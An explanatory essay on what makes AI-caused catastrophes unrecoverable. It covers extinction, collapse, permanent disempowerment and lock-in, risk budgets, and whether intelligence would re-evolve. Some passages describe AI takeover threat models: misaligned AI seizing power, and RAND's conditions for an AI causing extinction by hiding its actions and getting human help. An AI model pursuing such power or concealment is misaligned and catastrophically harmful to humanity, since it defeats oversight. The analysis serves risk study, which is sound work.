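# What makes an AI-caused catastrophe unrecoverable

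## What it means to call a catastrophe unrecoverable

A catastrophe is unrecoverable when it causes the permanent loss of something of great value. Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) apply the word to very different outcomes. AI might contribute to human extinction, a collapse of civilization that the survivors never reverse, a permanent loss of human control over events, or a world whose values and institutions nobody can change any more. Philosophers call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. The term has spread into proposals for regulating AI companies, where much depends on which disasters count as permanent.

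### Severity and permanence

Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills six billion people. States fall apart, factories stand idle, and the survivors live mostly by farming for several generations. But they still have libraries, seed stocks and ruins to copy from, and after three hundred years their descendants have hospitals, power grids and parliaments again.

Now suppose instead that, over some decades, companies, ministries and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better. Nobody dies as a result, and people are healthy and, by today's standards, rich. At some point, though, people permanently lose the ability to change what the systems do, whether by vote, strike or boycott.

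By any measure, the pandemic does far more harm at the time than the handover, but the pandemic ends and the handover does not. Severity is how much damage an event does while it lasts, and permanence is whether the damage ever ends. Neither implies the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, conclude from pairs like this that a death toll cannot measure how bad a catastrophe is for humanity's future. A large and healthy population could stay powerless for good, while the survivors of a disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people could still have a workable way to recover.

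A real AI takeover might kill many people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives admittedly rough guesses of the death toll if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. It puts expected deaths at about half of the people then alive, and the chance of literal extinction at around 25 percent. The seizure of power itself might kill most people or almost no one. Measuring these outcomes by deaths would make them look very different, even though humans would lose control in all of them.

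The distinction is older than the debate about AI. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but that most people would disagree. In a world of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people. The second would kill only 80 million more, but it would also prevent all future lives. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. This estimate matters only to those who accept his simplifying assumptions that the value of lives adds up and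 that it makes no difference when a life takes place.

Parfit's comparison also tacitly assumes that the surviving 1 percent have a good future ahead of them. If they and their descendants barely get by for the rest of the planet's habitable life, the 99 percent war causes much of the loss that Parfit assigns to the 100 percent war. The difference between the two wars therefore lies less in the extra 80 million deaths than in the survivors' prospects.

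### Existential and global catastrophes

For Bostrom, a risk is existential if it could cause the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or if it could ruin for good most of the potential that such life has to develop in desirable ways. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, compares this with a shorter definition by Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, who defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Neither definition mentions a number of deaths. Both rely heavily on the word "potential", and Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this word has its own problems.

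A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a worldwide disaster from which civilization may or may not recover. The pandemic is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because civilization recovers. Some writers treat existential catastrophes as simply the far end of the same scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it.

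The handover fits that scheme badly because daily life in it runs smoothly. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then an event that merely fixed the present state for ever would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child, who suffers nothing at the time but has a lifelong loss. So it seems better to treat the two categories as overlapping, since nobody would recognise some existential catastrophes as disasters while they were happening.

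For dangers with delayed effects, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent the outcome. In the handover, that point might come years before anyone tries to overrule the machines and fails.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: extinction, in which no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilization; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with survivors who can only ever forage because the environment is ruined, and dystopia with a totalitarian regime that holds the whole world "in chains".

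The four forms that an unrecoverable AI catastrophe might take map onto these types as follows.

| Form | What survives | What never returns | Ord's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No people | Human life | Extinction |
| Unrecovered collapse | People | Advanced civilization | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Permanent disempowerment | People and civilization | Meaningful human influence over civilization's direction | Unrecoverable dystopia, if the resulting future is bad enough |
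| Lock-in | People and civilization | The openness of some important feature of the world | Unrecoverable dystopia, if the fixed feature is bad enough |

Disempowerment and lock-in are of the same type, but they make different things permanent. After a permanent disempowerment, the world may keep changing quickly, but in directions that people no longer choose. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of the world. Humans may be the ones who keep that feature in place, for instance a ruling party with an incorruptible AI police force.

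The "if" in the last two rows is needed because neither lock-in nor the handover is necessarily a dystopia. Locking in a ban on slavery, for example, would not create one. Whether the people in the handover case, who are rich, healthy and powerless, live in a dystopia depends on what the AI systems do with the future and on how much self-government is worth in its own right. People who agree about every fact of the case could still disagree about the value of self-government.

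### What a claim about recovery leaves open

Ord's definition includes cases where the destruction is nearly complete but "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. To make clear that the loss need not be total, Convergence Analysis would have the definition refer to the loss of "the vast majority" of potential. In this usage, an unrecoverable collapse is one from which recovery is very unlikely.

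Sienicki and Sienicki use the word more strictly than Ord. They treat a low estimated chance of recovery as a description of what observers know, and irreversibility as a fact about what actually happens. Suppose a collapse leaves the survivors a 2 percent chance of rebuilding, and after nine centuries they succeed. The collapse was an existential catastrophe on Ord's usage, but not on the stricter one. Greaves shows an awkward consequence of the strict usage with the example of a worldwide dictatorship that looks permanent. As long as the regime might prove short-lived, nobody can be sure whether its rise was an existential catastrophe.

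Much of this trouble comes from treating "recoverable" as a complete description. A claim about recovery has to specify what must come back, to what level, who must regain it, and by when. A forecast of recovery also needs a probability.

Take the pandemic again, seen from the year after the virus and without knowledge of the happy ending.

Whether a catastrophe is unrecoverable depends on what has to come back. A population of eight billion, a working power grid, a chip industry and elected government could each return without the others. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who assesses a collapse to name the functions that matter, measure how far they have fallen, and say how much restoration would be enough. They do not require recovery to reproduce today's institutions.

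Whether a catastrophe is recoverable depends on who has to recover. If a catastrophe killed six billion people and shut down the factories, the dead would regain nothing, and most survivors would die long before the factories reopened. Only "civilization" or "humanity" would recover, through people not yet born. AI makes it harder to specify who has to recover. If AI systems rebuilt the grid and the factories and then kept them, industrial output would return, but humans would not have regained it.

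Whether a society has recovered can depend on the date chosen, since it might not have recovered after fifty years but have done so after three hundred. A claim that recovery won't happen by a given date can be checked, unlike a claim that it will never happen. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend recording a failure to recover by a certain date as exactly that. Calling the loss permanent takes further evidence about what closes off every realistic way back. Bostrom places the same burden on accounts of permanent collapse. Because one would expect people to rebuild eventually, anyone who says they won't has to explain why.

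A claim that a catastrophe is recoverable should specify what will be recovered, by when, and with what probability. To use invented figures, suppose that after a pandemic, the survivors' descendants have a 90 percent chance of regaining the industrial output of 2026 within a thousand years, but the countries that had elected governments before the pandemic have only a 5 percent chance of having them again within fifty years. Someone who saw only the industrial forecast would call the disaster recoverable, while someone who saw only the political one would call it close to hopeless.

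Published definitions often leave these blanks open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes both recoverable and unrecoverable cases, which may be sensible for emergency planners, who want to avoid both. But Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how fast to develop AI, counts only an irreversible loss of control as a catastrophe, so a probability for one of these events is not a probability for the other. Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some of this variation may come from people defining the term differently.

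### How AI can be the cause

AI can bring about these outcomes as an agent, as a tool, or as something people come to depend on. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended, and take power or resources to achieve them. People might use an obedient system to make a weapon, as in the pandemic, or to run a police state. Dependence can lead to these outcomes even when the AI has no unintended goals and its users mean no harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, they argue, people lose influence gradually, without a sudden jump in what AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks in much the same way. Its categories, as listed in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends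 solutions*, are malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and systemic risks, among them risks to human autonomy.

The cause of a catastrophe affects which obstacles to recovery remain afterwards. A virus does not plan against the people who rebuild, but an AI agent that has won a struggle for power may still be there, with a reason to stop them. If people have instead gradually become dependent on AI, they may face no opponent but still lack the skills and institutions they would need to make decisions for themselves again.

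### Risk budgets and three views of recoverability

Societies mostly learn to manage danger by trial and error, but as Ord remarked to Fitch, an existential catastrophe leaves no next time to apply the lesson. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies, concludes that assessors must estimate such risks in advance, because checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible. This explains the interest in a risk budget, which is a cap on the total risk that a society, a regulator or a company may accept over a stated period or project.

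*What is existential security?* quotes Ord's call for humanity to keep "a strict risk budget over our entire future", with risk treated as a non-renewable resource. The budget covers total risk because small risks accumulate. At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90 percent.

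The AI Futures Project sets its limit over a much shorter period, suggesting as an example that each company should keep existential risk below 1 percent per month. Gan shows how to convert such a monthly rate into a total probability. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 give a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project calls its 1 percent threshold enormously high in one sense and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours.

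A charge is the amount that one possible event takes from the budget. Engineers already use similar budgets. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, gives datasets, hardware and models an allowance each and tracks how much of the total each uses. A budget for catastrophes lists possible events instead, and it is far from obvious how large each charge should be. If the budget counts expected deaths, the pandemic's charge is large and the handover's is zero. If it counts only permanent losses, the handover's charge is its full probability, and the pandemic's is its probability multiplied by the chance that no recovery follows. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term for permanent losses that involve no large-scale disaster, because leaving it out would assume that nothing like the handover can happen.

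The size of each charge depends on how one defines irreversibility, and there are three main views. On the event view, features of the catastrophe itself, such as its death toll, determine whether it is recoverable. On the capacity view, recoverability is the chance that the surviving civilization regains what it lost. On the option-value view, irreversibility is the value lost when good futures become unreachable or much less likely.

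## Human extinction and what could come after it

Extinction seems to be the clearest example of an unrecoverable catastrophe, because it leaves nobody who might rebuild, as people could after a collapse, or rebel, as they could after a seizure of power. The people who died could not return, but some of what was lost with them could. The human species might come back if someone kept its genes and wanted to revive it. Intelligent life could evolve on Earth a second time, and a civilization from elsewhere could one day occupy this part of the universe.

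### How hard it is to kill everyone

To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Natural hazards seem very unlikely to do this. One estimate in the review, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, although that record comes mostly from ancestors who did not depend on the fragile systems of a modern civilization.

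The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try.

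Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A pandemic would have to be extraordinarily lethal to cause extinction, since a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team found that engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, with isolated communities as the main obstacle, and that deliberately heating the planet could leave humans nowhere to live. They judged that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

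According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to intend to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, and be able to get people's help and hide what it was doing. It would also have to be able to keep itself running without human labour, because it would still need to find survivors after society began to fall apart.

The requirement of a murderous goal is the weakest item on this list. It fits an AI that turns a known weapon on humanity, which is the kind of case RAND studied. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a route that doesn't require such a goal, in which a highly capable AI that is indifferent to human survival alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. Such an AI would still need enormous physical power.

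What comes after human extinction depends partly on whether AI can keep running without people. If an AI carries out the extinction itself, it will probably still be running when the last human dies. But if people use an AI to design a virus that kills everyone, the machines may stop within weeks, leaving the planet to animals and plants.

### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

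Philosophers who define existential catastrophe have had to decide which of these endings count. Greaves starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds that almost every part of it needs changing.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so Greaves specifies "premature" extinction.

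The word "species" is more problematic. If humans slowly evolved into something that biologists classed as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but that would not necessarily be bad. Greaves extends this reasoning to enhanced humans, other animals and AI. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacement need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers have what made humans special. In her account, humans are special because they are highly sentient, with more capacity for well-being than most animals, and intelligent enough to have raised their numbers and living standards and to have some prospect of settling other worlds.

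Greaves settles on the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She doesn't limit this to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", because if the Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good settlements on other planets, the empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. She still specifies life that originated on Earth, because an unrelated alien civilization in a distant galaxy would not make the end of that life any less of a loss.

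Bostrom's older wording is almost the same but lacks "sentient", which matters if an AI kills everyone and carries on for a billion years without ever feeling anything. Under Greaves's wording, this is an extinction. Under Bostrom's, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, so he would have to count the case under the other half of his definition, as a destruction of potential.

Greaves does not claim that everyone will find premature extinction terrible. It is enormously bad if the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. It may not be if we should care mainly about people who will exist anyway, or give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some people think humans harm other animals so much that an early extinction would be an improvement.

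Her definition also leaves unclear whether Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life would have gone extinct or only been interrupted if it evolved again after humans died out. The descendants of raccoons, for example, would fit that description if they built cities 100 million years after the last human died.

### The replacement argument

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that human extinction would mostly affect who occupies this corner of the universe, rather than whether anyone does. People often treat extinction as uniquely permanent because they think it would end civilization altogether. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would develop high intelligence and rebuild civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes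 uninhabitable. Even if none did, he gives around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle the region.

With both chances at 50 percent, the probability that nobody replaces humanity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If the replacements would be as good as a civilization descended from humans, the expected loss from extinction is then about 75 percent smaller than it first appears, which is MacAskill's own example. In general, the loss as a share of the value of humanity's future is

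1 − *rq*,

where *r* is the chance of a replacement and *q* is how good the replacement would be compared with a human-originating civilization. At MacAskill's *r* of 0.75, extinction would do no long-run harm if replacements were a third better than humanity (*q* = 4/3), and would be a long-run gain if they were better than that. If they were worse than an empty universe, *q* would be negative and the loss would be larger than if nothing ever replaced humans.

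This is consistent with Greaves's remark about distant aliens. The aliens she describes exist whether or not humans do, so they do not make up for human extinction, whereas those MacAskill describes settle here only because nobody else has.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

The evidence about what could follow human extinction comes from a dispute over why humans appeared so late. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may be able to support complex life for only another billion years or so. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it near the end of their habitable period. Carter explained the delay by "hard steps", evolutionary changes that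 are necessary for intelligence but very unlikely to happen in the time available.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) put this argument into statistical form in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They used the dates of four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each one normally takes, correcting for the fact that observers can exist only where every transition happened in time. After the correction, the dates count strongly against very short waits but cannot rule out very long ones, because a planet with observers would look much the same whether its history was mildly or extremely lucky.

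The team began with deliberately vague assumptions, spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude so that a wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 billion. The possible waits ranged from the doubling time of a bacterium to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. Under these assumptions alone, there was an 82 percent probability that intelligence had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing within the Earth's habitable lifetime. Adding the dates raised this probability to more than 99.9 percent.

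We can infer little from that number about MacAskill's mammals, which already have complex cells and sexual reproduction, so only the last transition would have to happen again. The study's closest match to their situation is a variant in which intelligence cannot evolve until vertebrates live on land, and those vertebrates have to wait for oxygen. Fast rates are much more plausible in this variant, but over 60 percent of the weight stays on rates that give intelligent life less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. The dates fit a long wait and an extremely long wait equally well, so how much weight the extremes get depends on the starting assumptions.

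*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) addresses the last step more directly. In the basic model, if intelligence takes *n* hard steps and a planet stays habitable for a time *t*, the final step should come on average at *nt*/(*n* + 1). Humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, which suggests four steps. Watson argues that long delays had to follow some steps while the planet changed, for instance while oxygen built up. Allowing 1.5 billion years for these delays reduces the number to two or three. He still counts the emergence of humans as one of them, since he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

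If Watson is right, MacAskill's first figure looks too high. A hard step is one expected to take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime, which is about 5.7 billion years in Watson's worked example. Suppose 800 million years remain, the low end of the range that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use. At a constant rate, the chance of a second technological species is at most 1 − e<sup>−0.8/5.7</sup>, or 13 percent. A 50 percent chance would require an average wait of no more than about 1.15 billion years.

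Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there may be no hard steps. Humans could not have lived on Earth for roughly the first 91 percent of its history because the air held too little oxygen, and fire-based industry needs even more oxygen than people do. On this account, humans appeared late because the conditions they needed took that long to develop. The paper also questions whether human intelligence is as unusual as it looks. Tool use, problem-solving and social learning are widespread among animals, and humans may have kept other species from following them by taking over the niche and driving out close competitors such as the Neanderthals. Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* draws the implication that another intelligent species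 could readily emerge if humans died out.

The ladder explains why no second technological species has appeared alongside humans, but not why none appeared in the 400 million years of breathable air before them. Mills and colleagues reply that an industrial civilization in the deep past might have left no trace geologists could recognise. This is a reason to doubt that none appeared, but it is not evidence that one did. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

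Many of today's mammals are social, large-brained and good at learning, which gives them a head start over the animals of 400 million years ago. That is probably the best reason for an estimate above 13 percent. The fossil record seems to offer little support for going above 50 percent.

The estimate also assumes that the mammals survive, which depends on what killed the humans. A virus that infects only people would not harm other mammals. Heating the planet until people could not live anywhere could kill most other mammals too, and an AI that remained and covered the land with machinery might not leave enough time or space for evolution.

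### Would aliens fill the gap?

Aliens would have to pass all the steps, not only the last, so the findings of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to them in full. In the three-transition version of their model (life, complex cells and intelligence), 94 percent of the weight falls on rates that give a planet like Earth less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence. For 70 percent of the weight, the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, so low that humans might well be alone in the observable universe. A 50 percent chance of alien settlers is hard to reconcile with these results.

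This result depends on the disputed assumption that our existence is no evidence of how common intelligence is, since observers always find themselves where intelligence evolved. Some philosophers instead favour the self-indication assumption, under which our credence in a possible world should increase in proportion to the number of observers it contains. That reverses the result and makes intelligence look common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the same reasoning would favour almost any bizarre theory that posits enough observers.

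If intelligence is common, it is also puzzling that no spacefaring species seems to have reached us. Mills and colleagues explain that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that. A spacefaring species nearby would have had ample time to get here, so the settlers would have to come from much further away or set out much later.

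MacAskill's two chances are also connected. If no species on Earth re-evolved intelligence in 800 million years, that would suggest intelligence is hard to evolve, which would make intelligent aliens less likely too. Someone might think intelligence is equally likely to be easy to evolve, with a 90 percent chance of each kind of replacement, or hard, with a 10 percent chance of each. Each kind would then have a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of getting neither would be 41 percent, rather than the 25 percent expected if the two were independent. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 is right only if the figure for aliens already assumes that intelligence did not re-evolve on Earth.

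The table below shows how much the loss from extinction varies with the assumptions. The 13 percent comes from the calculation above, and the 1 percent for aliens is invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Another species evolves | Aliens settle if not | Any replacement | Loss if replacement is equally good | Loss if replacement is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's figures | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 63% |
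| The last step is hard | 13% | 50% | 57% | 43% | 72% |
| Intelligence is hard everywhere | 13% | 1% | 14% | 86% | 93% |
| No complex life survives on Earth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The last two columns matter as much as the biology, but there is no evidence about them. MacAskill arrives at equal value by supposing that a sceptic who cannot predict how good any distant civilization will be should value them all equally. He suspects that most readers would rate non-human civilizations lower. If they are right, more of the loss from human extinction is permanent.

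### When the successor is an AI

If the AI that killed humanity is still running, a new civilization could follow without another intelligent species evolving on Earth or arriving from space. MacAskill expects that the AI would probably build a growing civilization of its own. Whether the extinction destroyed most of the future's value would then depend on what that civilization was like.

After human extinction, an AI that feels nothing could spend the rest of time turning planets into computers to calculate more digits of pi. It might be more intelligent than any human ever was, but nothing would go well or badly for anyone. On Greaves's account, that would be about as complete a loss as an empty planet. If the AI instead consisted of billions of minds that enjoyed their lives, were curious and cared about one another, then from an impartial point of view much of what made humanity valuable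 would have continued.

The AI's own sentience is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good future after human extinction. Greaves notes, crediting the philosopher Adam Bales, that an AI without feelings might create large numbers of other beings who live very well, in which case humanity's extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. But a sentient AI might fill its territory with suffering minds, which most people would consider worse than an empty universe. The AI's values matter because they determine which minds come into existence and how they live.

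MacAskill argues that worrying about AI takeover is hard to reconcile with doubting that anyone can predict which long-run futures will be better. If an AI civilization follows, the takeover is bad in the long run only if that civilization is worse than the human one would have been. That comparison requires the same kind of judgement as saying that the world would go better under American than under Chinese hegemony. He says that human-directed futures probably differ enormously in value too, in reply to the objection that they all resemble each other far more than any of them resembles an AI's.

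Some people don't take the impartial view and care about humans in particular, not only about minds with certain properties. They would lose what they care about even if the AI's descendants were wonderful. On any view, the AI would also have killed more than eight billion people, and a good successor could at most make up for the future those people's descendants would have had.

Relying on a good successor is also risky in practice, because people disagree about whether AI systems could be sentient and there is no accepted test. If humans let AI systems replace them because they wrongly believed the systems were sentient, no human would be left to discover the mistake.

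### Rebuilding humans from records

Some people who write about AI risk have suggested that even human extinction might not be permanent. An AI that cared a little about humanity, but found living humans in the way while it rebuilt the Earth, might let them die and bring humanity back later. It would keep human genetic data and use it to grow new people. With no humans alive to raise the first children, AIs would have to play the part of human society for a while, using internet archives to reconstruct the culture. In another version, the AI scans everyone's brain before they die, and later runs the scans as software or builds the people new bodies.

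This is speculation about technology that does not exist, but it helps distinguish losses that might be reversible from those that might not. Genetic data could bring back the species, and archives could bring back much of its recorded culture, though not a language nobody had written down or a craft nobody had filmed. Neither could bring back the people who had died. Brain scans might, if a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person, but many people think the copy would be someone else with the same memories.

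An AI's motive for rebuilding humanity is as doubtful as the technology. An AI that cared enough to do it could instead keep a few thousand people alive somewhere out of the way, which Vermeer estimates would be enough to revive the species. This would take very little effort for an AI that powerful. To let humanity go extinct and rebuild it later, the AI would have to value humanity enough to restore it but not enough to make that small effort now.

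Rebuilding humanity would also leave the AI in charge. It would decide when humans came back, how many there were and what they learned about their own past, and it could make them extinct again.

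## Collapse of civilization and the chances of rebuilding

After a collapse there are still people who could rebuild, so whether the loss is permanent depends on what they have to work with and how long they get. Writers define collapse differently. In a 2020 study of whether a collapse would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez used the word for a worldwide failure of industrial farming, power, water, transport and government that lasts more than six months. A Happier World, which makes videos summarising MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, used it for the loss of the ability to make most industrial technology. This second kind of collapse is the one that might be permanent, because it would be much harder to reverse than, for example, a year-long power failure that left the engineers and factories in place.

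### Unrecovered and unrecoverable collapse

Ord writes of "unrecoverable" collapse, which people could not reverse without extraordinary luck, while Bostrom writes of "unrecovered" collapse, which people never reverse. If the survivors of a pandemic had good land, libraries and coal, and were slowly rebuilding when an asteroid killed them all two thousand years later, their collapse would be unrecovered but not unrecoverable.

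People living after a collapse might be unable to tell whether recovery was possible. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of regaining industry in each century. They will almost certainly succeed eventually, but there is a 60 percent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that they will still be without industry after a thousand years, and a 21 percent chance after three thousand. Someone who was initially 50 percent confident that recovery was impossible should be 63 percent confident after a thousand years without it and 82 percent after three thousand. A long wait is therefore evidence that recovery is impossible, but not proof, and it is weak evidence if recovery would be slow anyway.

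Humans took much longer to start farming. According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, experts now date the origin of *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago. Humans have farmed for only a little over 10,000 of those years. After the first 280,000, an observer could reasonably have concluded that humans were incapable of farming.

Calling a collapse unrecoverable therefore takes a lasting obstacle, such as a ruined climate, a missing resource or an enemy. A simple model separates such an obstacle from bad luck. Let *r* be the yearly chance that the survivors regain industry and *m* the yearly chance that something wipes them out first. If both stay constant, the probability that they ever recover is

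*r* / (*r* + *m*).

If *r* is zero, the collapse is unrecoverable. If *r* is above zero, the survivors may still die out before they rebuild. For natural hazards, *m* is probably below the 1 in 870,000 given in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review. At that level of risk, even survivors who needed tens of thousands of years to rebuild would probably succeed. Most of the dispute about rebuilding is therefore about *r*, and whether anything could hold it at or near zero.

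### Enough people

Repopulating the Earth might take even fewer people than the few thousand that Vermeer suggested. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, one with enough genetic diversity to last, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would not necessarily die out. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several genetic diseases.

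Rodriguez then works through three catastrophes and asks how many people would still be alive after the famine and fighting that followed.

| Killed at once | Left alive | Other damage | Survivors she expects in the longer run | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
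| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, worse nuclear winter | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere. If it did, most of the deaths would come afterwards, because stored food and other supplies would keep billions of people alive for only several months to a year. Sociologists who study disasters have found that people mostly cooperate rather than loot, but in those disasters people could expect help to arrive. Rodriguez thinks that without that expectation, armed groups would fight over the remaining supplies until few enough people were left for the supplies to support them.

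Much of her optimism about avoiding extinction comes from a calculation. If *n* groups of survivors each have a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *p<sup>n</sup>*. With 800 groups that each have a 99 percent chance of dying out, this comes to about 1 in 3,000. With 80 such groups it is 45 percent, and with 8 it is 92 percent. She expects the survivors to live far apart and face mostly local dangers, such as droughts or contaminated wells.

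This result depends mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 10 percent chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction cannot fall below 10 percent, however many groups there are.

Her figures vary in quality. The number of Ashkenazi founders is an estimate from genetic data. The food calculation starts from real stocks but uses what she calls particularly poor sources, and it ignores spoilage. The longer-run survivor numbers and the odds she gives in words are her own judgements, and she spent between one and ten hours on most of the separate questions. She calls the study a first step. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation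 that end in extinction.

### Food and farming

The survivors would have to produce their own food before the leftover supplies ran out or went bad. Rodriguez expects those supplies to last between one year and about a decade. Without industrial methods, the Earth could feed far fewer people than it does now. She cites estimates of about 10 million for hunter-gatherers with very basic tools, and up to 3 billion for people who farm well by traditional methods and eat little meat.

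Most people in rich countries have never grown their own food, and even fit, well-supplied people have died for lack of survival skills. More than a hundred men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic, among Inuit who had lived there for generations, because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that a modern survivor could look such skills up. She searched a best-selling survival handbook for the techniques that several lost expeditions had lacked, and found nearly all of them. But reading about a technique does not make someone able to use it, so existing farmers are a better reason for confidence. According to What We Owe The Future, about two billion people in developing countries live on farms smaller than two hectares. That figure comes from surveys, but Rodriguez is guessing when she says that more than 50 million of them could carry on without bought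 seed, fertiliser or fuel.

Cooling after a nuclear war could make it harder for survivors to grow food. In the models Rodriguez uses of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Australia and New Zealand might still be able to farm, and Australia now produces about six times as many calories as its people eat and New Zealand about four times. Some climate scientists think the models exaggerate the cooling, which would in any case fade within about ten years.

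Warming lasts much longer. MacAskill's best guess, in the same notes, is that warming from fossil fuels would stay at roughly its initial level for ten thousand years. But even 15°C of warming, far more than anyone expects this century, would not push North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the main food crops. It could still ruin harvests in other ways, such as through drought, and many people would starve, but it does not look like it would stop farming everywhere.

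### Keeping knowledge

Farming can return while more complicated skills disappear. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. Archaeologists cannot tell apart the tools made in the two places before then. On the island, bone tools gradually became rarer and vanished about 3,500 years ago. Some groups had once lived largely on fish, but the islanders were disgusted when Captain Cook's men offered them fresh fish in 1777. The usual explanation is that a small population has few experts and few pupils who surpass their teachers, so difficult skills get slightly worse with each generation.

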